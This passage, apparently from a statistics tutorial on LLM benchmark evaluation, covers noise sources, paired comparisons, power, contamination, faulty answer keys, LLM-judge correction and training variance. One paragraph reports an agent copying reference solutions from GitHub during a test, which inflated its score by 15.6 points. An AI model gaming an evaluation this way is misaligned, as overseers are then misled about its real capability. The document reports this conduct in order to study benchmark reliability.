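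The best k also depends on costs. Suppose a new item costs c to write and check, and each answer costs e to generate and grade. A test with m items and k answers per item costs m(c + ke). For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when (B + W/k)(c + ke) is smallest, which happens at

k = √(Wc/(Be))

If new items are free, k should be 1, because an answer to a new item is always better than another answer to an old one. With the typical values of B and W that Zhou and colleagues found, five answers per item would be best if a new item cost as much as 88 answers. The exact number isn't critical, since even if items cost ten times that much, five answers per item would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would. An evaluator who can't add items should collect repeated answers until W/k is small compared with B.

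For benchmark accuracy, the first repeat also matters because without it the evaluator can't tell how precise the score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and want to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs. If each task gives the same result in all five runs, one run per task gives the exact average. But after only one run per task, an evaluator can't rule out that the other four would have gone differently, and an interval with guaranteed coverage has to allow for that.

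Cheng and colleagues propose running every task once and a random subset of tasks a second time. They use the share of repeated tasks whose two results differ to bound how much the unseen runs could change the score. With 880 tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs, an evaluator can repeat 220 tasks. They compared this method with picking 1,100 runs at random from the full grid, using recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Their method gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

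### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise, unless the model will also be used at that temperature, because this can turn answer noise into item noise. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false test with one token per question, and the pᵢ are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always picks its more probable answer, so every pᵢ above one half becomes 1 and every pᵢ below it becomes 0. B rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and W falls from 1/6 to 0.

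The total is 1/4 at either temperature, so a single run is no more precise than before. However, an evaluator could have averaged away the 1/6 by collecting more answers, but can reduce the 1/4 only by adding items. For a test with one-token answers, scoring each answer by the probability of the correct token removes W without this side effect.

A lower temperature can also change the accuracy itself. If the pᵢ are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3, but at temperature zero the model gets 3/4 of the items right. B rises fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The variance of a single run falls slightly, from 0.222 to 0.188, but the smaller error bar is for the accuracy at temperature zero, not the original accuracy.

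Wang saw the same pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise contributed more than answer noise to the variation in differences between models at a temperature of 0.2, and less at 0.8. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

### Mixed models

The formulas so far work with averages of grades. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) instead describes the chance of a correct answer with an equation. In a simple version, the chance p that model j gets item i right satisfies

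log(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ + bᵢ

The left side is the log-odds of success. Each model has its own fixed number αⱼ, and the item effects bᵢ are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The name "mixed" refers to this combination of fixed and random effects. Random effects can also represent groups. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of AI research, compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. Its equation has a fixed effect for each language model and each question, and a random effect for each paper to account for the relation between answers about the same paper.

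Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to their results on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The textbook interval around the simple average was too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes B. For population accuracy, three methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average had the widest intervals. A formula that used several answers per item gave narrower intervals because it reduced W/k, and the GLMM gave even narrower ones.

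That last gain depends on extra assumptions. In the simple version above, an item's difficulty shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, and difficulties follow a normal distribution. A model that is unusually strong in chemistry would break the first assumption on a test with many chemistry questions. Keller and colleagues claim the gain only for statistical models that fit the data, and note that a GLMM offers some ways to check the fit.

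A GLMM also shows where the variation comes from. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, performance varied more between questions, but answers to the same question were more consistent. On the fallacies task, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeated answers would be more useful there.

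A GLMM's output is on the log-odds scale, so it can't be read directly as accuracy. Suppose αⱼ is 2 and σ is 3. The model then succeeds 88% of the time on an item of average difficulty, but its population accuracy is only about 72%, because hard items lower the average more than easy items can raise it. Variances on this scale can't go into the formula (B + W/k)/m either. Hardy and colleagues, who fitted a Bayesian GLMM to 29,923 results from agent benchmarks, used the conventional value of π²/3 for the random variation in a single result on this scale. A GLMM adds little for an evaluator with one model and a few hundred items. It is more useful when many models have taken the same test, especially if some results are missing.

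### Two models on the same items

Suppose two models each answer the same 500 questions once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 325 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 110 |

Model A scores 73% and model B scores 70%. If the evaluator had only these two scores, the standard error of the difference would have to come from adding the two variances:

√((0.73 × 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.30)/500) = 2.9 points

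Adding the two models' variances would be right if they had taken separate tests. When they answer the same questions, the sum counts the noise from the choice of questions twice, although an unusually easy set would raise both scores and change the difference little. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions.

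The easiest way to include the covariance is to work with the difference in grades on each item. It is 1 on items that only A gets right, −1 on items that only B gets right, and 0 on all others. If x and y are the shares of items that only A and only B get right, the average difference is x − y and the average squared difference is x + y. The paired standard error is therefore

√((x + y − (x − y)²)/m)

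In the example, x is 0.08 and y is 0.05, so the paired standard error is √((0.13 − 0.0009)/500), or 1.6 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. The lead is about 1.9 times the paired standard error, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, but only 1.05 times the unpaired standard error.

McNemar's test reaches nearly the same answer by another route. If the models are equally good, each of the 65 items on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either of them, like a coin toss. The number that A wins then has a mean of 65/2 and a variance of 65/4. If A wins b of these items and B wins c, the test statistic is

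z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

which is 15/√65 = 1.86. Wang shows that this is the large-sample form of the sign test, and that bootstrapping the items gives almost the same result. The 435 items with matching grades don't appear in the formula because they contain no evidence about which model is better.

When there are few disagreements, the evaluator should use the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a language model for Yiddish, uses this exact version to compare that model with Llama 3.1 8B. In the example with 65 disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. For a split of 41 to 24, the figure is just under 5%, so changing a single item would make the difference significant at the 5% level.

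For one of its tasks, the test in *MameLoshnLM* counts individual words, but words from the same sentence form a group and shouldn't be treated as independent. For grouped items, Miller puts the differences in grades into the clustered formula in place of the grades.

The normal interval for a difference has the same weakness on small tests as the one for a single score. If A wins four items out of 20 and B wins none, the interval runs from 2 to 38 percentage points and excludes zero. But if A and B were equally likely to win each item on which they differ, one of them would win all four one time in eight. If B wins none, A must win at least six items for an exact two-sided p-value below 5%.

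Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons on 3 to 100 items, mostly with positively correlated grades. All the non-Bayesian intervals had much too little coverage on small tests, while a Bayesian model that estimated both accuracies and their correlation did well. When they fixed the accuracies in advance, the paired normal interval was about as good as the Bayesian one if the two models were equally accurate, and worse if their accuracies were further apart. They recommend the paired Bayesian model but also consider it reasonable to ignore the pairing and give each model's accuracy its own Beta posterior, which is simpler and gives wider intervals when grades are positively correlated.

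### How noisy real comparisons are

Wang measured paired noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of graded answers from many tests. When two models have similar accuracy a and answer each question once, the total variance of the difference between their grades on one question is usually close to a(1 − a), the variance of a single model's grade. The paired standard error is therefore about equal to the standard error of one score, √(a(1 − a)/m), and smaller than the unpaired one by a factor of √2.

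A simple theory reproduces this rule. Suppose the two models have the same pᵢ on every item, and the pᵢ follow a Beta(a, 1 − a) distribution, which puts most items near 0 or 1. Each model's answer noise is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is a(1 − a)/2. The item noise cancels completely because the models have the same pᵢ, so the total noise is the sum of the two models' answer noise, a(1 − a).

The rule is useful when a developer publishes scores without the grades for each item. For the two models with 73% and 70% on 500 questions, it gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. The true standard error was 1.6 points because those models agree more than a typical pair.

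Wang also found that at ordinary temperatures, between 0.7 and 1, answer noise usually exceeds item noise in paired comparisons. Averaging several answers per item can therefore make a comparison much sharper. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows the effect for models that solve about half of the problems:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
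|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

At first sight this contradicts Zhou and colleagues, who found that repetition hardly narrows an interval. Their result concerns a single model's score, where item noise is at its full size. In a comparison, the item noise that the models share cancels, but their answers vary independently, so all of the answer noise remains:

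variance of the difference = (D + W_A/k + W_B/k)/m

Here D is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' pᵢ. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, B was 0.188 and W was 0.055 for GPT-4.1, and B was 0.203 and W was 0.041 for GPT-4.1-mini. But in a comparison of the two models with one answer per problem, answer noise would account for more than half of the variance if the correlation between their pᵢ were above about three quarters.

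Wang's rules have exceptions. When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, their guesses are independent and the total noise is closer to the unpaired value. Item noise can also dominate at low temperatures. The study covers only tests of correctness. It also doesn't correct for grouped questions, so its error bars would be too narrow for tests such as DROP.

Average accuracy over repeated answers is the right measure for a user who will take the first answer, but it can mislead in other cases. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers, the evaluator can be certain that B is better, but the difference may be too small to matter, and a majority vote over many answers would give both models 100%. In another of Wang's examples, model A solves every problem 10% of the time, while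 B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a program can check the answers, a user could keep asking A until it had solved every problem, while B would never solve more than half.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

Before paying for a comparison, an evaluator can calculate how large a difference it is likely to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8. In a paired comparison where the models disagree on a share d of the items, the standard error is about √(d/m), so

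detectable difference = 2.8 × √(d/m)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, applies this formula and finds that a smaller gain can be better evidence than a larger one. A gain of 3.0 points from one type of change was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from another, because the first change altered the grades on far fewer items. The table gives the detectable difference in percentage points:

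| Items | 5% disagreement | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 8.9 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The first cell is empty because the difference between two models can't exceed the share of items on which they disagree. The formula gives 6.3 points, but the largest possible difference is 5. Some published tables overlook this limit. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lists a detectable difference of 11.6 points for 26 items and 3% disagreement, even though 3% of 26 items is less than one item. Its main conclusion, that the five best systems on its 322-item test are too close to rank, still holds. Those systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, and the detectable difference at the paper's stricter 1% significance level is also 3.6 points.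 The largest gap between them is 2.8 points.

Small tests of agents can detect only very large differences. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 paired scenarios per comparison. With the exact McNemar test, the smallest detectable difference is about 18.5 points if the two conditions disagree on 10 scenarios and 42.4 points if they disagree on all 45.

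To find the number of items for a chosen difference δ, Miller turns the formula around and includes repeated answers:

m = 2.8² × (D + W_A/k + W_B/k)/δ²

Miller's advice to put at least 1,000 questions in a new test comes from this formula, with δ = 3 points, D = 1/9 and no answer noise, which gives 969. But D should be 1/12, which gives 727 questions, because Miller assumes evenly spread pᵢ and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. (A correlation of one third would give 1/9.) Leaving out answer noise changes the result much more. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, W is 1/6 for each and the test needs about 3,600 questions. With ten answers per question, it needs about 1,000.

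Comparing two models takes fewer questions when they agree more often. At the 13% disagreement in the earlier example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,130 questions with one answer each. The example used 500 questions, which gave at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was 4.5 points or more, so the inconclusive result is not evidence that the two models are equally good.

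### Comparing many models

A leaderboard with 37 models contains 666 pairs. If all 37 were equally good, about 33 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Holm's method has the same guarantee and finds at least as many real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/666, the next smallest with 0.05/665 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

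*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, has a leaderboard of this size and reports the effect of the correction. The correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.000075. With 100 paired observations, this raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 at the stricter threshold would take almost three times as many observations.

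An evaluator can detect smaller differences by making fewer comparisons. Comparing each model only with a chosen baseline takes 36 comparisons instead of 666, and lowers the detectable difference to about 0.40 standard deviations. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* uses Dunnett's test, which is designed for comparisons that share a baseline, and finds no significant difference between four of its models and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This design is only valid if the evaluator picks the baseline before seeing the scores.

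Even without such a correction, neighbouring models on a leaderboard can be hard to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models by score and compared each with the next, using a paired bootstrap that resampled problems and attempts. At the ordinary 95% level, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate, including all of the top three. For every model but one, the 95% interval for its rank covered two to four places.

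## Test sets that are not random samples, and grading mistakes

All the intervals so far assume that the items are random draws from the stated population and that every grade is correct. If either assumption fails, the score shifts but the interval stays about as wide as before. Suppose a fault raises a model's expected score by three points, from 79% to 82%. With 200 items, a 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 80% of the time. With 2,000 items, it does so only about 6% of the time, much as coverage fell with test size in Messing's Chatbot Arena data. An evaluator can't detect such a fault by adding items, repeating answers or resampling, and has to look for other signs.

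### Questions chosen because models failed them

Benchmark builders often throw out questions that are easy for current models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, kept a question only if Claude Haiku 4.5 met at most 60% of its grading checklist, averaged over five attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a set of software tasks and picked 51 of the 642 as a Hard split, mainly because at least two of five model families had failed them. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are level on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30.

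An interval for a filtered test is valid only for questions that would pass the same filter, and which questions pass depends on the models used for filtering. Suppose a model's chances pᵢ of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the builder keeps the questions the model fails in a single attempt. The model scores 50% on the original pool and 0% on the kept questions in the filtering run, but 33% on them in a new run, because their average pᵢ is 1/3. A different model that also scores 50% on the pool, but whose chances on each question are unrelated to the first model's, still scores 50% on the kept questions.

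An evaluator can detect this fault by rerunning the models used for filtering on the questions that were kept. These models will score higher than they did during filtering, but they will rank lower against other models than they do on unfiltered questions, so it is safest to leave them out of the comparison.

### Test items in the training data

If a share s of the items leaked into a model's training data, and the leak raises the model's accuracy on them from p to r, its score rises by s × (r − p). For example, if 20% of the items leaked and a model that would otherwise get 70% right now gets all of them right, its score rises six points, from 70% to 76%. Its interval also becomes slightly narrower, because the score is closer to 100%.

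The clearest sign of a leak is a model that writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, let it keep writing after its answer, and counted the other test items it reproduced in full with their reference answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval programming problems and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

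The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This is a harsh correction, since the model might have solved many of those items anyway. On HumanEval, where only 6 of the 164 items had not leaked, its score fell from 100% to 3.66% even though it solved all six. On GSM8K it got about 92% of the leaked items right and about 86% of the rest. Even that comparison is uncertain, because a model can learn from an item without reproducing it word for word.

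Agents can reveal in their reasoning that they already know what a task's hidden tests check. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, asks for a four-part harmony but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference fix for a software bug from a fragment of the task description.

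An agent with network access can also find the answers during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed in the original SWE-Bench Pro. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the 731-task test.

Some benchmarks keep part of the test secret so that leaks show up as a gap between public and private scores. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, publishes one part, runs its leaderboard on a hidden part, and holds 672 items in reserve in case the hidden part leaks. An evaluator has to compare any gap with the noise in both parts. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, has 500 public and 500 private tasks, so the gap has a standard error of about 3 points. The observed gaps ranged from −0.8 to 9.6 points, averaging 8.4 for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source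 ones. All the models were tested on the same two halves, so an easier public half would raise every gap. The difference between developers is therefore better evidence of a leak than the gaps themselves.

Small public subsets are much less informative. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models scored on average 3.8 points lower on 30 public items than on 112 private ones, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.3 points. That interval comes from resampling the models, so it doesn't include noise from the choice of items. For a single model, the standard error of the gap is about 9.5 points.

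Statistical leak detectors have a similar weakness. Many of them compare a model's responses to the suspect items with its responses to items it can't have seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) finds that they often pick up differences in difficulty or construction between the two sets rather than leaks.

### Building the test again

A more direct check is to build a new test the same way the original was built. If the original items were a random sample and none had leaked, the two scores should differ only by sampling error. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for a standard set of labelled photographs, and *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did it for GSM8K with a new set called GSM1k. The most recent case in the table, from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, uses MaxxBench, which changes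 the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

| New test | Old and new items | Drop in points | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 and 10,000 | 11 to 14 | about 0.5 |
| GSM1k | 1,319 and about 1,200 | up to 8 | about 1.8 at 70% accuracy |
| MaxxBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | the same 89, altered | 13.3 | below 6.9 |
| MaxxBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro | the same 89, altered | 15.8 | below 6.3 |

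The MaxxBench standard errors are calculated as if the two versions were separate tests with one attempt per task. The correct standard errors should be smaller, because the tasks are paired and each model had several attempts.

The ImageNet drop is more than 20 standard errors, yet the models kept almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on the old test also corresponded to more than one point on the new one, whereas we would expect less than one point if later models had adapted to the old images. The likelier explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. Closely following the recipe for the old test therefore did not reproduce its population of images, and the textbook error bar was far too short to cover how a model would do on another test made the same way.

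Several model families did consistently worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K across nearly all their sizes, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that GSM8K items had leaked into their training data. At 95% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 0.9 points, so the comparison could still miss a drop of about a point in the strongest models.

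*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) addresses unequal difficulty by requiring a rebuilt test set to pass four statistical tests of similarity to the original. It replaced part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and across 20 models found gaps of up to 16 points between a model's scores on the two versions. Passing the statistical tests doesn't prove that two sets are equally hard, because the tests can easily miss a difference when a set is small.

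For altered tasks like MaxxBench's, the main doubt is whether the changes made them harder. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) reran a well-known experiment that added irrelevant details to mathematics problems, and found that removing ambiguous questions eliminated most of the drop in accuracy.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code in SWE-bench Verified by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code without changing what it does. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise caused no drop on tasks created after the models' release, so it had not simply made the tasks too hard. This control makes their result stronger evidence of memorization than MaxxBench's larger drops.

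Scores don't always drop on fresh tests. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used new editions of two national exams and found no consistent decline through 2026.

### Wrong answer keys

If a share e of the items have a wrong answer key and a model gets no credit on them, its score is (1 − e) times its accuracy on the rest. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU items to an expert re-annotation that flagged 374 of them, or 6.25%. If all 374 have wrong keys and a model gets no credit on them, it would score about 89% with 95% accuracy on the rest, and 93.75% with perfect accuracy on the rest.

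Harder benchmarks tend to have more mistakes because fewer people can check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 66% of the benchmark's tasks, but they counted every task that needed its own change, including 223 where only the grading files needed work.

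In one task, the hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". Repairing the instructions made a clear difference. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that no earlier configuration had solved. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

An answer key is suspect when several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, or when scores level off below 100% and the same items account for the failures. If a model passes an item whose key is unreasonable, that suggests it saw the answer in training. OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

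OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Auditing only failures is good for finding tests that reject correct work, but it mostly misses tests so weak that wrong work passes, so an evaluator should also check a random sample of all the grades. If 5 of 100 sampled grades are wrong, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%.

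### Correcting for a model judge

When no answer key exists, a second language model often does the grading. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true share of right answers is p, the judge accepts p × Se of the answers correctly and (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) by mistake. The observed accuracy is on average

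a = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in p gives a = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

p = (a + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. With an observed accuracy of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the true rate is 0.65/0.80 = 0.8125. To check this, take 1,600 answers of which 1,300 are right. The judge accepts 1,235 of the right ones and 45 of the 300 wrong ones, for a total of 1,280, or 80%.

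This judge understates accuracy above 75% and overstates it below. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 55%. The judge also shrinks every difference between models to 80% of its true size, because Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, is 0.80.

The two judge rates are themselves estimates from answers that people have graded, and their uncertainty belongs in the interval. With c₁ right and c₀ wrong answers in that calibration set and m answers graded by the judge alone, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the delta method on these proportions to get

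variance = [a(1 − a)/m + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/c₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/c₁]/J²

Suppose m is 1,000 and people graded 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The standard errors for the example are:

| What the error bar includes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Raw judge score, no correction | 1.3 points |
| Correction, with judge rates treated as exact | 1.6 points |
| Correction, with uncertainty in the judge rates | 2.8 points |
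| The same, with unlimited judged answers | 2.4 points |

The corrected interval runs from 75.7% to 86.8%. Two hundred human grades on a random sample of the model's answers would have given a standard error of 2.8 points without any judge, so the 1,000 judged answers add almost nothing in this case. A shorter interval requires more human grades or a better judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also proposes a small pilot to decide how many right and wrong answers people should grade. Here the best split of 200 is about 145 right and 55 wrong, which lowers the standard error only to 2.7 points.

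The bootstrap can also account for uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper made similar points. GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled the scientific papers, drew new values for both rates from binomial distributions, and reapplied the correction.

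The correction for judge errors assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the test answers as on the calibration answers. Suppose two models are both right 81.25% of the time, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for model A and 0.90 for model B, whose correct answers are less conventional. The evaluator calibrates on A's answers and uses the same correction for both models. B's raw score is 75.9% and its corrected score is 76.2%, so A appears to lead by five points even though the models are equally accurate.

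Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the bias from such a mismatch grows in proportion to 1/J. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The interval for the second included zero, the value at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In one such comparison, shared calibration ranked the better model lower, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, and the difference between the J values, before trusting a corrected comparison.

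An alternative called PPI++ starts with the average human grade for a model's answers. It adjusts that average by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on all the answers and the judge's average on the human-graded ones. PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations when J was low, but it requires human grades for every model.

A corrected score below 0% or above 100% suggests that the judge rates are wrong for these answers or too uncertain. A reported failure rate of exactly zero is also suspect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure types in a customer-service agent. When that judge finds no failures, the formula has no failure count to scale up, and only human checks can bound the true rate.

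Judges also change when their developers update them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that Qwen 3.6 graded about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5, while a new version of Mistral gave 93% of a pool of answers the same score. Regrading the same set of about 200 answers after each update would reveal either problem.

### Wording, scaffold and missing answers

A score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the items' difficulty. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks with three scaffolds:

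| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.29% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and its interaction with the model explained 0.36%. These are small shares of the variation in single attempts, but in the overall scores they amount to a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, twice the 0.9 points from ordinary sampling error on 642 tasks. Adding tasks would reduce only the sampling error. Nearly all of the scaffold effect comes from one model, Inkling, so a test on only the other two models would have missed it.

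Wording can have a similarly lasting effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has 136 families of four prompts. For most of its 18 models, nearly every family had at least one prompt that the model solved in at least three of six attempts. But about half of the shortfall in a stricter score, which rewards consistency, came from prompts that a model failed all six times.

How missing answers are counted also affects the score. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) counts runs that produced no output as failures, and reports pass rates of 65.8% for GPT-5.5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.4. Such runs made up 7% of GPT-5.5's total and 10% of GPT-5.4's. Without them, the rates would be about 70.8% and 67.2%, and GPT-5.5's lead would shrink from 5.3 points to about 3.5. Counting them as failures is right if a user would also get nothing, but not if the evaluator's own software failed. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools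 that check citations, 180 of DeepSeek-R1's 831 verdicts were connection errors recorded as "uncertain". These errors made its false-alarm rate appear to fall by 30 points. Evaluators can catch such faults by counting blank, cut-off and unreadable answers separately for each model.

If a claim is about the model in general, and users will choose among many reasonable set-ups, the evaluator should treat the set-up as another random factor rather than part of what is being tested, and sample several. Inkling averages 88.5% over its three scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If those three were a random sample of scaffolds, the standard error of the average would be 2.3 points. With so few scaffolds, the 95% interval would extend 4.3 standard errors on each side, from about 79% to 98%. The Wilson interval for Inkling with mini-swe-agent alone runs from 87.3% to 92.0%, and the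 score with Pi falls outside it.

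## Uncertainty that comes from training the model

Every interval so far has been for a single trained model, but the delta method was meant to estimate how much accuracy would change if the developer retrained the model on other data or with another random seed. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model many times, which is simple but takes a lot of compute. Such experiments have found that accuracy varies between training runs by a few hundredths of a percentage point to several points. They also show that the spread of a few retrained models' scores on one test set can be a misleading estimate of this variation.

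### Retraining many times

The bootstrap described earlier resamples the test items. The retraining bootstrap resamples the training data:

1. Draw n examples with replacement from the n training examples.
2. Train a new model from scratch on this resample.
3. Score it on the same test set as before.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 and take the standard deviation of the scores.

A developer who skips step 1 and changes only the seed measures seed variation, which comes from the random initial weights and usually also from the order of the training examples. Resampling the data with the seed fixed measures data variation instead.

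In *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning*, Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021) applied both methods to a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The network classified about 69% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

| What changed between runs | Number of runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 | 0.45 points |
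| Training data and initial weights | 100 | 1.0 points |
| Initial weights | 16 | 1.45 points |

The last figure is rough because it comes from only 16 runs, but the initial weights clearly mattered more than the sample of training data. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the standard deviation was only about 0.05 points in all three cases.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, seem to have found the opposite, but the two studies don't really conflict. They studied five tasks and trained 200 models for each source of variation. Resampling the data had the largest effect. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. But they scored each model on the examples that its resample had left out, so the test items changed along with the training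 data. A binomial formula for the test items alone came close to the observed spread, so the variation from resampling is mostly item noise.

Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. On average, this produced as much variation as the initial weights did. A developer who reruns the training with the same settings doesn't measure this variation.

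The main obstacle to training many copies of a model is computing time. Nilsen and colleagues found that about 50 networks were enough for stable error bars on predicted probabilities. Training 50 CIFAR-10 networks took over seven and a half hours on one graphics card, almost six times as long as their version of the delta method. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. Each copy took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's AI chips, so 50 copies would take 225 days on the same chips.

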